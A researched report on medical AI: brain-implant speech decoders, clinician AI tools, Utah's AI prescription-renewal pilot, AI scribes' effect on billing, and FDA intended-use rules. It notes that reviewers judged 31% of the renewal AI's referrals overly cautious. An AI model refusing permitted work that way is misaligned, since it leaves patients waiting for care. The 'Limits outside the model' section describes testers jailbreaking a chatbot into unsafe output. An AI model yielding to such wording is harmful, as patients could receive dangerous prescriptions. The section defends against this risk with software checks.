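The first safeguard is to train the decoder to ignore inner speech. The researchers gave it recordings of attempted sentences labelled with their sounds and imagined sentences labelled as silence. This can work because attempting a word and imagining it differ in more than the strength of brain activity. They also differ along what the researchers call the "motor-intent" dimension, a general shift in brain activity that reflects whether the person means to move. The retrained decoder produced no output for nearly all imagined sentences and did about as well as before on attempted ones.

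The researchers tested the method only on stored recordings, not while someone was using the system. The recordings contained sentences that people had been told to imagine, and spontaneous thoughts may produce different signals. The method is no use to patients who want to communicate by inner speech, since it discards the signal they need.

Those patients would need the second safeguard, a keyword that unlocks the decoder. The user thinks "chittychittybangbang", chosen because it sounds distinctive and rarely comes up, and the system then shows the imagined sentence that follows. In a test with one woman, half of the 80 trials began with the keyword, and the system responded correctly in 79.

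That is a promising result from a small test. Even if all 40 trials without the keyword stayed locked, a system that wrongly unlocked 7% of the time would do the same in about one test out of twenty. The true rate may well be far lower, but measuring it would require testing the system over days of ordinary thinking instead of on 40 prompted sentences. Once unlocked, the decoder still got 43% of words wrong with a vocabulary of only 50.

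Even when the lock is on, the computer has to decode the user's inner speech all the time to detect the keyword. The lock keeps the words off the screen, but anyone who controlled the software or obtained the raw recordings could bypass it. Harrell's privacy mode addresses a separate risk by stopping the system from storing data. A patient who relied on inner speech would probably want both protections.

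### Company trials and plans for healthy users

Peracha and colleagues note that several companies are trying to turn this kind of research into medical products for people with paralysis. Two have moved towards trials for speech. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, began its human trials with cursor control. In May 2025 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given its speech implant "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is not approval. That September its co-founder DJ Seo said a speech trial would begin in October. Paradromics announced in November 2025 that the FDA had allowed it to start a trial of its own speech implant, initially with two people. Early trials like these mainly test whether a device is safe and effective enough to study further.

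Giving implants to healthy people is still an ambition. Seo said in 2025 that he could imagine an otherwise healthy person receiving a Neuralink implant within three or four years, and Musk has long described a closer union of people and AI as the company's eventual aim. A successful trial in people who cannot speak would be weak evidence that healthy people should have the operation.

Healthy users would benefit much less from an implant. Harrell went from about 7 words a minute to 56, but someone who can talk manages about 150 without surgery. Most people can also move a mouse more easily than he can move his cursor. An implant for healthy users would have to offer something that a voice, a keyboard and a phone do not, and none of the BrainGate2 results indicates what that might be.

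The best results also come from attempted speech, which a healthy person would produce out loud. Healthy users could mouth the words silently, as Harrell does, but a lip-reading camera might then do the job without surgery. The obvious attraction for them is silent communication by inner speech, for which error rates are much higher and privacy safeguards have barely been tested. Implants for healthy people would therefore probably decode inner speech instead of attempted speech, and there is less evidence that such implants are useful.

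Harrell's reason for accepting the risk would not apply to a healthy volunteer either. He writes that people with ALS "have a different calculation of risk", and that losing his voice completely would have taken away his livelihood and cut him off from society. The home-use study does not establish how large the surgical risk is. BrainGate2's main purpose is to assess safety, but Card and colleagues do not report those results. They also did not systematically study the effects of wearing the device for a long time.

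How long an implant lasts would matter more to a healthy 30-year-old than to most people with advanced ALS. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who used a simpler implant at home for seven years. Control eventually became unreliable because the brain signals had weakened, and the researchers found no sign of a technical fault. If the disease caused the decline, a healthy user might do better. But seven years in one patient cannot show whether an implant would last for decades or how safely surgeons could replace it.

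Some of the evidence should also apply to healthy people, whose brains probably represent speech sounds in a similar way, and work on wireless implants would help anyone who had one. Harrell's own priorities are a portable system, no hardware sticking out of his head, and a decoder that goes straight from brain activity to voice. He wants people with a medical need to be able to get an implant "with a doctor's note", and thinks the technology is good enough for people with ALS to have it now.

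## Assistants for clinicians and an agent that renews prescriptions

Requiring a doctor's note, as Harrell suggests for speech implants, keeps a product within its intended use by controlling who can get it. Some companies that make AI assistants for clinicians similarly check that each new user has a medical licence. The alternative is to open a system to patients but limit what it can do. Utah is testing this approach with an AI agent that renews prescriptions.

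### OpenEvidence and the people who use it

OpenEvidence is an AI service that answers clinicians' medical questions and cites supporting research. NBC News reported in April 2026 that about 65% of US doctors used it. People who are not clinicians have limited access.

A study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026 measured how quickly clinicians took up OpenEvidence. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The study covered 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who asked 270 million questions.

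Between 35% and 88% of these questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a summary on the Swiss website iamedicale.org. A dermatologist who asks about heart failure is less likely than a cardiologist to notice a wrong answer. The summary adds that a third of the questions concerned treatment and only 14% diagnosis, whereas most published tests of such tools cover diagnosis or exam questions. The study did not measure whether the answers were right or what happened to the patients. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

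### What a provider number proves

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026. It searches medical sources and drafts notes, referral letters and instructions for patients. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, the service is free for physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. To sign up, they need an ordinary ChatGPT account, a National Provider Identifier (NPI) and a licence that an outside verification company can confirm.

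An NPI is a ten-digit number that the US government gives to healthcare providers, mainly for billing. The government publishes the numbers in a searchable registry, so knowing a doctor's number does not prove that you are that doctor. Having an NPI also does not prove that a doctor may practise, because states issue medical licences and the federal government does not vouch for them when it assigns a number.

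The licence check fills the second gap by confirming that a person with that name and number may currently practise. It fills the first only if the verification company also checks that the person signing up is the licence holder, and OpenAI's instructions do not explain how the verification company does this. Even a perfect check at sign-up cannot stop a doctor's husband from using her account later, or the doctor from asking about her own child. The check also does not test her knowledge of the subject she is asking about.

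The check also keeps out some people who look after patients, since OpenAI's list does not include registered nurses, medical students or relatives who manage a patient's drugs at home. A hospital can buy a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, for a wider range of staff. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence began offering hospitals free systemwide deployment on 4 December 2026. As a result, hospitals may soon do more of the checking themselves, because they know who works for them and can close an account when someone leaves.

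Little evidence shows how many patients, students or carers use tools made for clinicians, and the *JAMA* study included only clinicians. Patients have little reason to borrow a doctor's login when they can ask the ordinary version of ChatGPT about their symptoms. The licence check therefore does little to keep medical answers from the public. It mainly determines who gets the clinical features free and who can sign the privacy contract that OpenAI requires before a clinician enters patients' records.

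### When a patient reads an answer written for a doctor

An answer that is right for a doctor can still mislead a patient. Apixaban, a blood thinner, is commonly prescribed for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The usual dose is 5 milligrams twice a day. Doctors halve it for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: they are 80 or older, they weigh 60 kilograms or less, or their blood creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is at least 1.5 milligrams per decilitre.

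A doctor who gets this answer from an assistant would look up the patient's creatinine, or order a test if there is no recent result. An 83-year-old man who weighs 75 kilograms might read the same answer, see that he is over 80 and halve his dose, which would increase his risk of a stroke if his kidneys are healthy.

Doctors' questions also often depend on work they have already done. A doctor who asks about rare causes of fatigue has usually ruled out anaemia and an underactive thyroid. For a patient who has not had these ruled out, the rare diseases in the answer are much less likely than it suggests.

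OpenAI tells clinicians that they remain responsible for all care decisions and should check the information. When ChatGPT drafts instructions for a patient, a clinician is supposed to review them first. A patient who gets an answer directly has no clinician to review it. Doctors working outside their specialty are in between, because they can order the blood test but may not know that the answer has left out a fourth condition.

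### How the Utah pilot works

Doctronic, the company behind Utah's renewal agent, has since 2023 also run a free public chatbot that discusses people's symptoms, anonymously by default. The company offers video visits with a doctor for $39. The renewal agent is a separate service for people in Utah who already have a prescription.

Doctronic proposed moving its AI from giving information to authorising treatment by renewing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the rules. Utah's licensing division promised not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. This waiver does not cover the company's public chatbot or its other products. The renewal system went live in January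 2026.

A renewal goes through these steps.

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside identity service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug, dose and name, and compares the name with the verified identity.
3. Doctronic looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.
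4. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
5. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists see that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a doctor. The system is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose, and patients can renew only a limited number of times before they must see a clinician.

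The agent may renew only the drugs on a list of about 190 entries attached to the agreement. They include statins, blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamins, but also blood thinners and steroids. The list leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances such as opioids.

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
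|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which draws on interviews with the company's founders, describes phase two differently, with doctors checking only 10% of cases. The state can amend the plan in writing. If it has agreed to this version, doctors will review renewals for about 100 of those 1,000 patients instead of all of them.

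### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

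The system referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor instead of recommending renewal. Reviewers agreed with 69% of these decisions and called the other 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would spare some patients a delay, but the system would probably also approve some requests that it now correctly refers to a doctor.

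Doctronic's own doctors did the rating, and the published accounts do not give the number of cases. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase one covers 250 patients and had not ended, so the figures probably come from no more than 250 people, some of whom renewed several drugs. If there were 250 requests, the system recommended renewal for 180, and reviewers questioned about 16 of those. Even if none of the 180 recommendations had been dangerous, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be as high as about one in 60. This follows from a standard rule of thumb for events that have not yet occurred:

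highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because a second doctor reviewed only the recommendations that the first had questioned, and might also have questioned some that the first accepted. The reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they could agree with a renewal even if a missing blood test result would have ruled it out.

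The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its doctors and the AI disagreed as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. This is reassuring about the pilot as a whole, but it is little evidence of how safe the AI is on its own, because a doctor could stop any bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

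The office had no robust evidence of benefits either. It planned to measure most of them in later phases, and so far had only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle often cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. He attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the drugs, but faster renewals could help with only part of that, because the difficulty includes cost as well as expired prescriptions.

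### Limits outside the model

Outside testers got Doctronic's public chatbot to give unsafe output, but this does not show that the renewal system sent a dangerous prescription to a pharmacy. The state's AI office acknowledged that the testers had identified "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage", but said the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely. It also said that "hard stops" prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

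The state's reply depends on the difference between instructing a model not to do something and making it unable to do it. A language model receives both its developer's instructions and the user's messages as text. Training makes the model likely, but not certain, to follow the developer's instructions when the two conflict, and a persistent user may find wording that gets around them.

A limit outside the model does not depend on the model's obedience. The model can only request a renewal, and ordinary software sends it to the pharmacy if it meets fixed conditions:

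send the renewal only if the drug is on the list, **and** the name matches the verified identity, **and** the dose matches the latest record, **and** the supply is for 30, 60 or 90 days

If a user persuades the model to request an opioid, the software checks the request against the list, finds that the drug is not on it, and stops. The software does not process the conversation, so no argument made there can change the result. The agreement requires all of these conditions but does not specify which ones Doctronic must enforce in separate software.

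Such software can check only facts available from a reliable source. It can compare a dose with a pharmacy record, but it depends on the AI's questions and the patient's honesty to find out whether someone on a blood thinner has noticed unusual bruising. A fixed list therefore protects well against requests for forbidden drugs but not against bad renewals of permitted ones, which is why the human review matters.

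The renewal system's limits apply no matter who uses it, whereas a licence check fails when someone borrows a doctor's account. But the same kind of limits would make OpenEvidence useless, because doctors value being able to ask it almost anything, and a list of 190 permitted questions would be too short. Checking the user is more practical when a system only gives information to someone trained to judge it. When a system can act without such a person, its maker needs to limit what it can do.

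### The dispute with the medical board

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after patients could use it. In a letter of 20 April, the board recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Its members argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor reconsiders the dose and looks for side effects, new interactions and signs that the drug has stopped working. Without that review, they wrote, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

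The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data and future proposals. They also noted that the board is only advisory, and complained that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter without discussing it in a public meeting.

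Pavelle told News From The States that Doctronic was taking part in the process as designed, with safeguards and physicians involved. The state's main argument was strong in April, but it applies only to phase one, so it doesn't address the board's other worry about what would happen once doctors stopped approving each renewal.

Much of the disagreement is about what the AI should be compared with. The board compares it with a doctor who reassesses the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) compares it with common practice, in which a covering doctor may approve a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency 30-day refill of many drugs without a doctor's authorisation. Compared with these practices, the AI's list of questions might be an improvement.

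The office relied only partly on this comparison. It conceded that Surescripts lists the drugs a patient received but not their blood tests, new diagnoses or doctors' notes, and that these matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record or arrange a free video visit before renewing, but decided against this because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and some of them would lose access to a service meant for people like them. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and ask those who decline why.

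One of the office's arguments for this softer rule is weak. The office argues that records matter less because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, it notes that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes new laboratory checks for several other listed drugs. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. Those on apixaban and two similar drugs would have to answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. The office also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

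These changes would make the limits safer but the service less convenient. A rural patient who uses Doctronic because the nearest clinic is two hours away might then have to go there for a blood test.

In the memorandum, the office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals, because the AI was making the kind of judgement for which doctors are liable. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it was unclear whether the company would bear the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, because courts had not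 yet had to decide.

In May the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the call for suspension, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene, although federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either.

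### From renewals to first prescriptions

About seven months after launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. By then, the state and the board had set up a joint working group. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the board, lists the removal of one drug from the formulary, better requirements for medical records, clearer liability terms and the start of an independent evaluation. An evaluation by people outside Doctronic should be more informative than the results so far, especially if the evaluators judge cases without seeing the AI's recommendation.

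The original agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to a year. It is unclear whether the state granted it. Doctronic hopes to add drugs to its list, including diabetes injections, once it has shown that the system is safe.

Utah has allowed other companies to go further than Doctronic. In October 2026 it announced three more pilots, which could eventually provide medications and care plans without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). In one, Nolla Health's app issues first prescriptions for acne; Doctronic's agreement forbids its system to issue first prescriptions. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) says the app uses pictures of the patient's face and answers to set questions to choose among treatments approved in advance. The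 app offers only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and does not treat severe acne.

A doctor approves each of Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app issues prescriptions by itself, and doctors review them afterwards each day. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The wrong acne cream usually does less harm than the wrong blood thinner, so Utah has given the AI more power over treatment where errors matter less. The state also approved this new purpose openly, under a separate agreement with its own limits, instead of letting an existing system gradually take it on.

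## Medical note-taking systems and hospital billing

An AI scribe is software that records a conversation between a patient and a clinician and drafts the medical note. Hospitals adopted scribes to relieve clinicians of paperwork, but the notes now also help hospitals to bill more. Scribes acquired this new purpose without anything like Utah's separate agreement for the acne app. The same clinicians still use them, so this is a goal shift without a population shift. A scribe can also drift towards diagnosis, and the British product TORTUS raises that question, but the American dispute is mainly about money.

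### From a conversation to a note

The clinician asks for the patient's consent and starts recording. Speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript. A language model picks out the medically relevant parts and arranges them into a note with the patient's history, the findings, the clinician's assessment and the plan. The clinician corrects the draft and signs it. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* lists typical errors to look for, such as crediting a remark to the wrong speaker or keeping a statement that someone later corrected. If a patient says she takes two tablets a day and then remembers that it is one, the draft may still list two tablets.

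Clinicians who use AI scribes often report feeling better. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 263 clinicians at six American health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe from the company Abridge. Among the 186 clinicians in the burnout analysis, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The others were left out mainly because one system had not asked about burnout. The study had no comparison group, and 179 of the 451 people who enrolled did not complete both surveys. The surveys were not anonymous, and Abridge sent out most of them. Some of the authors worked for Abridge, though the two who did the statistics took no money from it.

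AI scribes save less time than the change in burnout might suggest. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) summarises a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. Doctors with the AI scribe Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than doctors without a scribe, while Microsoft's DAX made no clear difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which would dilute any benefit. A scribe may also make work less tiring without making it much shorter, because the doctor can look at the patient instead of the keyboard.

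### From a note to a bill

American insurers pay for most care according to codes. After a visit, a medical coder or software reads the note and assigns codes for the patient's conditions and the clinician's services. Office visits have five levels, and insurers pay more for higher ones. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* explains that since 2021 the level has depended on either the total time or the complexity of the medical decisions.

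Suppose a woman sees her doctor about her blood pressure. It is well controlled, and he renews her tablets. As she gets up to leave, she mentions that she is still taking her thyroid medicine. He asks whether she has had any symptoms and tells her to stay on the same dose. A visit to renew a prescription for one stable long-term condition is normally billed at level 3, but managing two such conditions raises it to level 4.

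A doctor typing up his notes in the evening might leave out the thyroid condition, and the coder would bill level 3. The scribe recorded the exchange, so its draft includes both conditions and the coder bills level 4. The patient received the same care, but the visit costs perhaps $10 to $40 more, according to Trilliant Health's illustrative range. She may have to pay the difference herself if her insurance has a high deductible.

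The higher code is correct if the doctor assessed her thyroid condition. If he only nodded when she mentioned it, the condition should not count towards the billing level, even though the note correctly lists it. Billing for more than the care justifies is called upcoding.

"Coding intensity" is a more neutral term than "upcoding". It can refer to the number of diagnoses per visit or to billing for more intensive services (McDill 2026, *New research study will provide the first rigorous, nationwide evidence*). It rises when clinicians upcode, but also when they document more completely or treat sicker patients.

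Recording an extra diagnosis can increase what a hospital is paid. Insurers usually pay a fixed amount for a stay, based on the patient's diagnosis-related group, and a second condition can move the patient into a higher-paying group. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the example of a stroke patient whose record also lists kidney disease. The association is a federation of insurers, which pay the higher bills.

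### How billing became a selling point

Hospital note-taking was tied to billing before AI scribes arrived. Hospitals already had software that reminded doctors to add diagnoses, and researchers had found rising coding intensity in American hospitals years before scribes were common. Companies have, however, changed how they sell scribes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, contrast earlier marketing about saving doctors time with a July 2025 announcement by the scribe company Ambience, which promised that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". They think competition is partly responsible for the change. Doximity, a network for doctors, gives its scribe away, so companies that charge for theirs need to offer more than a transcript.

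Vendors used their customers' results to market AI scribes. Dai and colleagues cite Riverside Health in Virginia, which recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that raise payments for sicker patients, and a Texas cancer practice where the average number of diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. In online discussions analysed in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, many clinicians also valued scribes for capturing the wording that payment rules require, and several doubted that scribes would let them see more patients.

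Paige Nong and Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota set out the likely consequences of AI scribes in *JAMA Health Forum* in January 2026. Neprash summarises their argument in *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, published by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the work. Scribes could reduce health spending if fewer clinicians burned out and quit, but spending may rise instead because billing tools are so common in these products. A scribe costs $300 to $500 per user per month, so employers may press clinicians to see more patients to recover the cost. A scribe could also turn a preventive check-up into a visit about a medical problem, and the patient might learn of this only from an unexpectedly high bill. Neprash and Nong present these as risks and call for better evidence of how often they occur.

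### Bills after adoption

Trilliant Health, which sells advice to both hospitals and insurers, examined bills from six large health systems that had publicly announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for existing patients and by 13 to 20 points for new ones.

This does not show that scribes caused the increase. The analysis did not include systems without scribes for comparison, the billing rules changed in 2021, and most of the adoption came late in the period. Trilliant Health's earlier research found that the share of existing patients' visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% in doctors' offices generally between 2018 and 2023. The two analyses are not directly comparable, but much of the rise at the six systems may be part of this general trend.

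A University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) study handles this problem better. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 UCSF doctors who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of the scribe = change among adopters − change among non-adopters

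Comparing the two groups cancels out the effect of a new billing rule that affects both equally. Adopters billed an extra 1.81 relative value units a week. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, uses these units to set doctors' fees. UCSF puts the increase at 5.8%, while visits rose by 2.8%, so roughly half of the gain came from more visits and half from billing more per visit.

The extra billing was worth $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare rates. That is less than the $3,600 to $6,000 a scribe costs at the prices Neprash quotes, so her concern about pressure to add visits is plausible. Private insurers often pay more than Medicare. Holmgren said in Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* that the figure was low because large health systems don't make their money from office visits.

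Doctors at UCSF chose whether to use an AI scribe, and those who did may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. The two groups' billing had followed similar trends beforehand, so this is less of a worry. The researchers could not determine whether the scribe users' higher bills were justified.

Other estimates are higher. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the UCSF figure. The institute's director, Caroline Pearson, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all privately accepted that "scribes are increasing coding intensity". Her account is second-hand, but the providers had little to gain from admitting this.

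### The insurers' analysis

The largest sums in the dispute come from the insurers. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025 for Blue Cross Blue Shield plans with about 62 million members. They work for Blue Health Intelligence, the association's data partner. Inpatient costs per member rose about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and they attribute about a fifth of that to coding intensity. They estimated its cost as follows:

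added cost = actual spending − spending if the share of complex cases had stayed at its 2022–23 level

This attributes the entire rise in complex cases to coding, including any part that came from sicker patients. To check whether care had also changed, the analysts looked at anaemia from blood loss in women giving birth, which doctors sometimes treat with a transfusion.

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
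|---|---|---|
| Anaemia, hospitals with fast growth in the diagnosis | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growth hospitals had only about one extra transfusion for every 20 extra diagnoses. But most women with the diagnosis at the other hospitals had no transfusion either. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association, whose members work in hospital finance, points out in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors treat many cases with iron or observation. The fast-growth hospitals also started at about half the diagnosis rate of the others, so they may have been missing cases. That could explain a rise to about 8%, but it explains a rise to 12.3% less well.

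An audit at one hospital system provides stronger evidence of upcoding. The share of its maternity admissions with the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years, and fewer than a fifth of the cases reviewed met clinical criteria. The insurer and its own obstetrician reviewed the cases. Wennberg and colleagues do not report what software the hospital system used.

They inferred the role of AI from the timing and from companies' announcements, but hospitals were adopting two kinds of product at once. Scribes listen to conversations, while coding software searches the whole record for billable conditions. Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026) quotes the association as observing that some of these diagnoses can come from a single laboratory value. Coding software could find anaemia, for example, in a blood test without any recording, so the maternity figures are weak evidence about scribes in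 particular.

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's widely quoted national totals are even less certain. The association said in *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* that $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending "may be tied to" more aggressive coding with AI. The announcement gives no method for either figure, and neither appears in the analysis by Wennberg and colleagues, which does not cover outpatients. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that the association published another estimate in September 2026, of $942 million over two years.

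### Upcoding or better records

Hospitals' defenders, including Stack, argue that fuller notes correct years of under-recording. Trilliant Health suggests that doctors used to bill too little because their notes were incomplete or they feared accusations of fraud. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the trend mainly to older and sicker patients, changes in coding rules, and the move of simpler cases out of hospital, and adds that AI makes coding more precise.

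These explanations probably account for part of the trend, but an ageing population cannot explain why a diagnosis tripled among new mothers at some hospitals and barely changed at others. The association also cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which it describes as a measure of how sick patients are. Hospitals calculate that index from the payment groups they assign patients to, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

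Insurers have responded with downcoding, which means paying for a lower level of visit than the doctor billed. Dai and colleagues report that Cigna began downcoding many level 4 and 5 visits in October 2025 unless the records clearly supported the higher level. The hospital association objects that some insurers downcode automatically without reading the records, and that insurers have themselves exaggerated how sick their members are to get higher payments from Medicare. If insurers cut fees for every clinic instead, clinics that never bought a scribe would lose money because of other clinics' billing.

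### What accuracy checks miss

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, took neither side. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a short briefing rather than an audit, concludes that the tools' effect on spending is uncertain and that few independent studies have tested their accuracy.

More accuracy tests would help keep patients safe, but they would not have revealed the shift towards billing. In the thyroid example, the note matches what the patient and doctor said. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note, which would catch a scribe that invented symptoms. A scribe designed to capture every billable remark could still get a perfect score on such an audit.

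Trilliant Health argues that insurers could settle the dispute by checking claims against the scribes' records of each visit. But GAO notes that some tools do not keep recordings or transcripts, and the clinicians in the Abridge study told patients that theirs would be erased after a short period. Routine checks on claims may not help much either, since billing at UCSF rose while the proportion of claims that insurers refused did not change.

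To detect the shift, a hospital would have to compare diagnoses and billing levels before and after adoption, preferably with clinicians without scribes as a comparison group, and check whether treatment also changed. Nong and Neprash are making a similar comparison nationally using Medicare claims, in a study due to finish in December 2026. It should give a much better estimate of how much scribes add to spending. But claims do not record what happened in the consulting room, so the study may still not show whether the doctor assessed the thyroid condition or only acknowledged it.

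## How regulators define intended use and respond when it changes

No regulator had to approve the use of AI scribes to raise hospital bills, because medical device law covers only products that their makers intend for a medical purpose, and billing is not one. Regulators in the United States, the EU and the UK all start from the maker's intention, but they differ in what evidence of it they consider and in how they respond when people use a product for something else.

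### Evidence of intent in the United States

In 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA defines a product's intended use as the seller's "objective intent", the purpose that the seller's words and conduct reveal. Labels, advertisements, salespeople's remarks, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale all count as evidence.

Suppose the company with the cough program labels it only for helping clinics choose which patients to X-ray. One of its salespeople then tells a factory owner that it will keep infectious workers out of the building. Even if the box says "for clinical use only", the FDA could treat workplace screening as an intended use, and the company has no authorisation for that.

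A company often learns that doctors use its device in ways the label does not mention. A 2021 revision to the regulation made clear that this knowledge alone does not create a new intended use for a device lawfully on the market. Regulators can still consider it alongside other evidence, such as sales visits to clinics that could only want the device for the unlisted use.

Doctors have much more freedom than manufacturers. A federal statute stops the FDA from interfering when a practitioner uses a lawfully marketed device on a patient for any condition. A patient may have a problem that nobody has studied in a trial, and Congress left doctors to judge how to treat it. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics because of a positive cough test therefore breaks no FDA rule, but the company would if it advertised the program for that purpose. American law thus restricts a goal shift mainly when the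 maker takes part in it.

### What the January 2026 guidance exempts

In January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents, widening the range of products it does not actively regulate. The one on general wellness products now gives more weight to what the maker claims. A wristband that estimates blood pressure through the skin can now count as a wellness product if it poses little risk, its maker offers it only for wellness, and it does not claim to diagnose disease or guide treatment. Six months earlier, the FDA had sent the wearable maker Whoop a warning letter about a blood pressure feature, arguing that measuring blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure.

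The other document covers clinical decision support, software that helps a clinician choose a test or treatment. Congress had already excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device in 2016, on four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information such as patient records and guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to check the reasons for its recommendations independently, instead of relying mainly on the software. The cough program fails the first condition because it analyses a sound signal.

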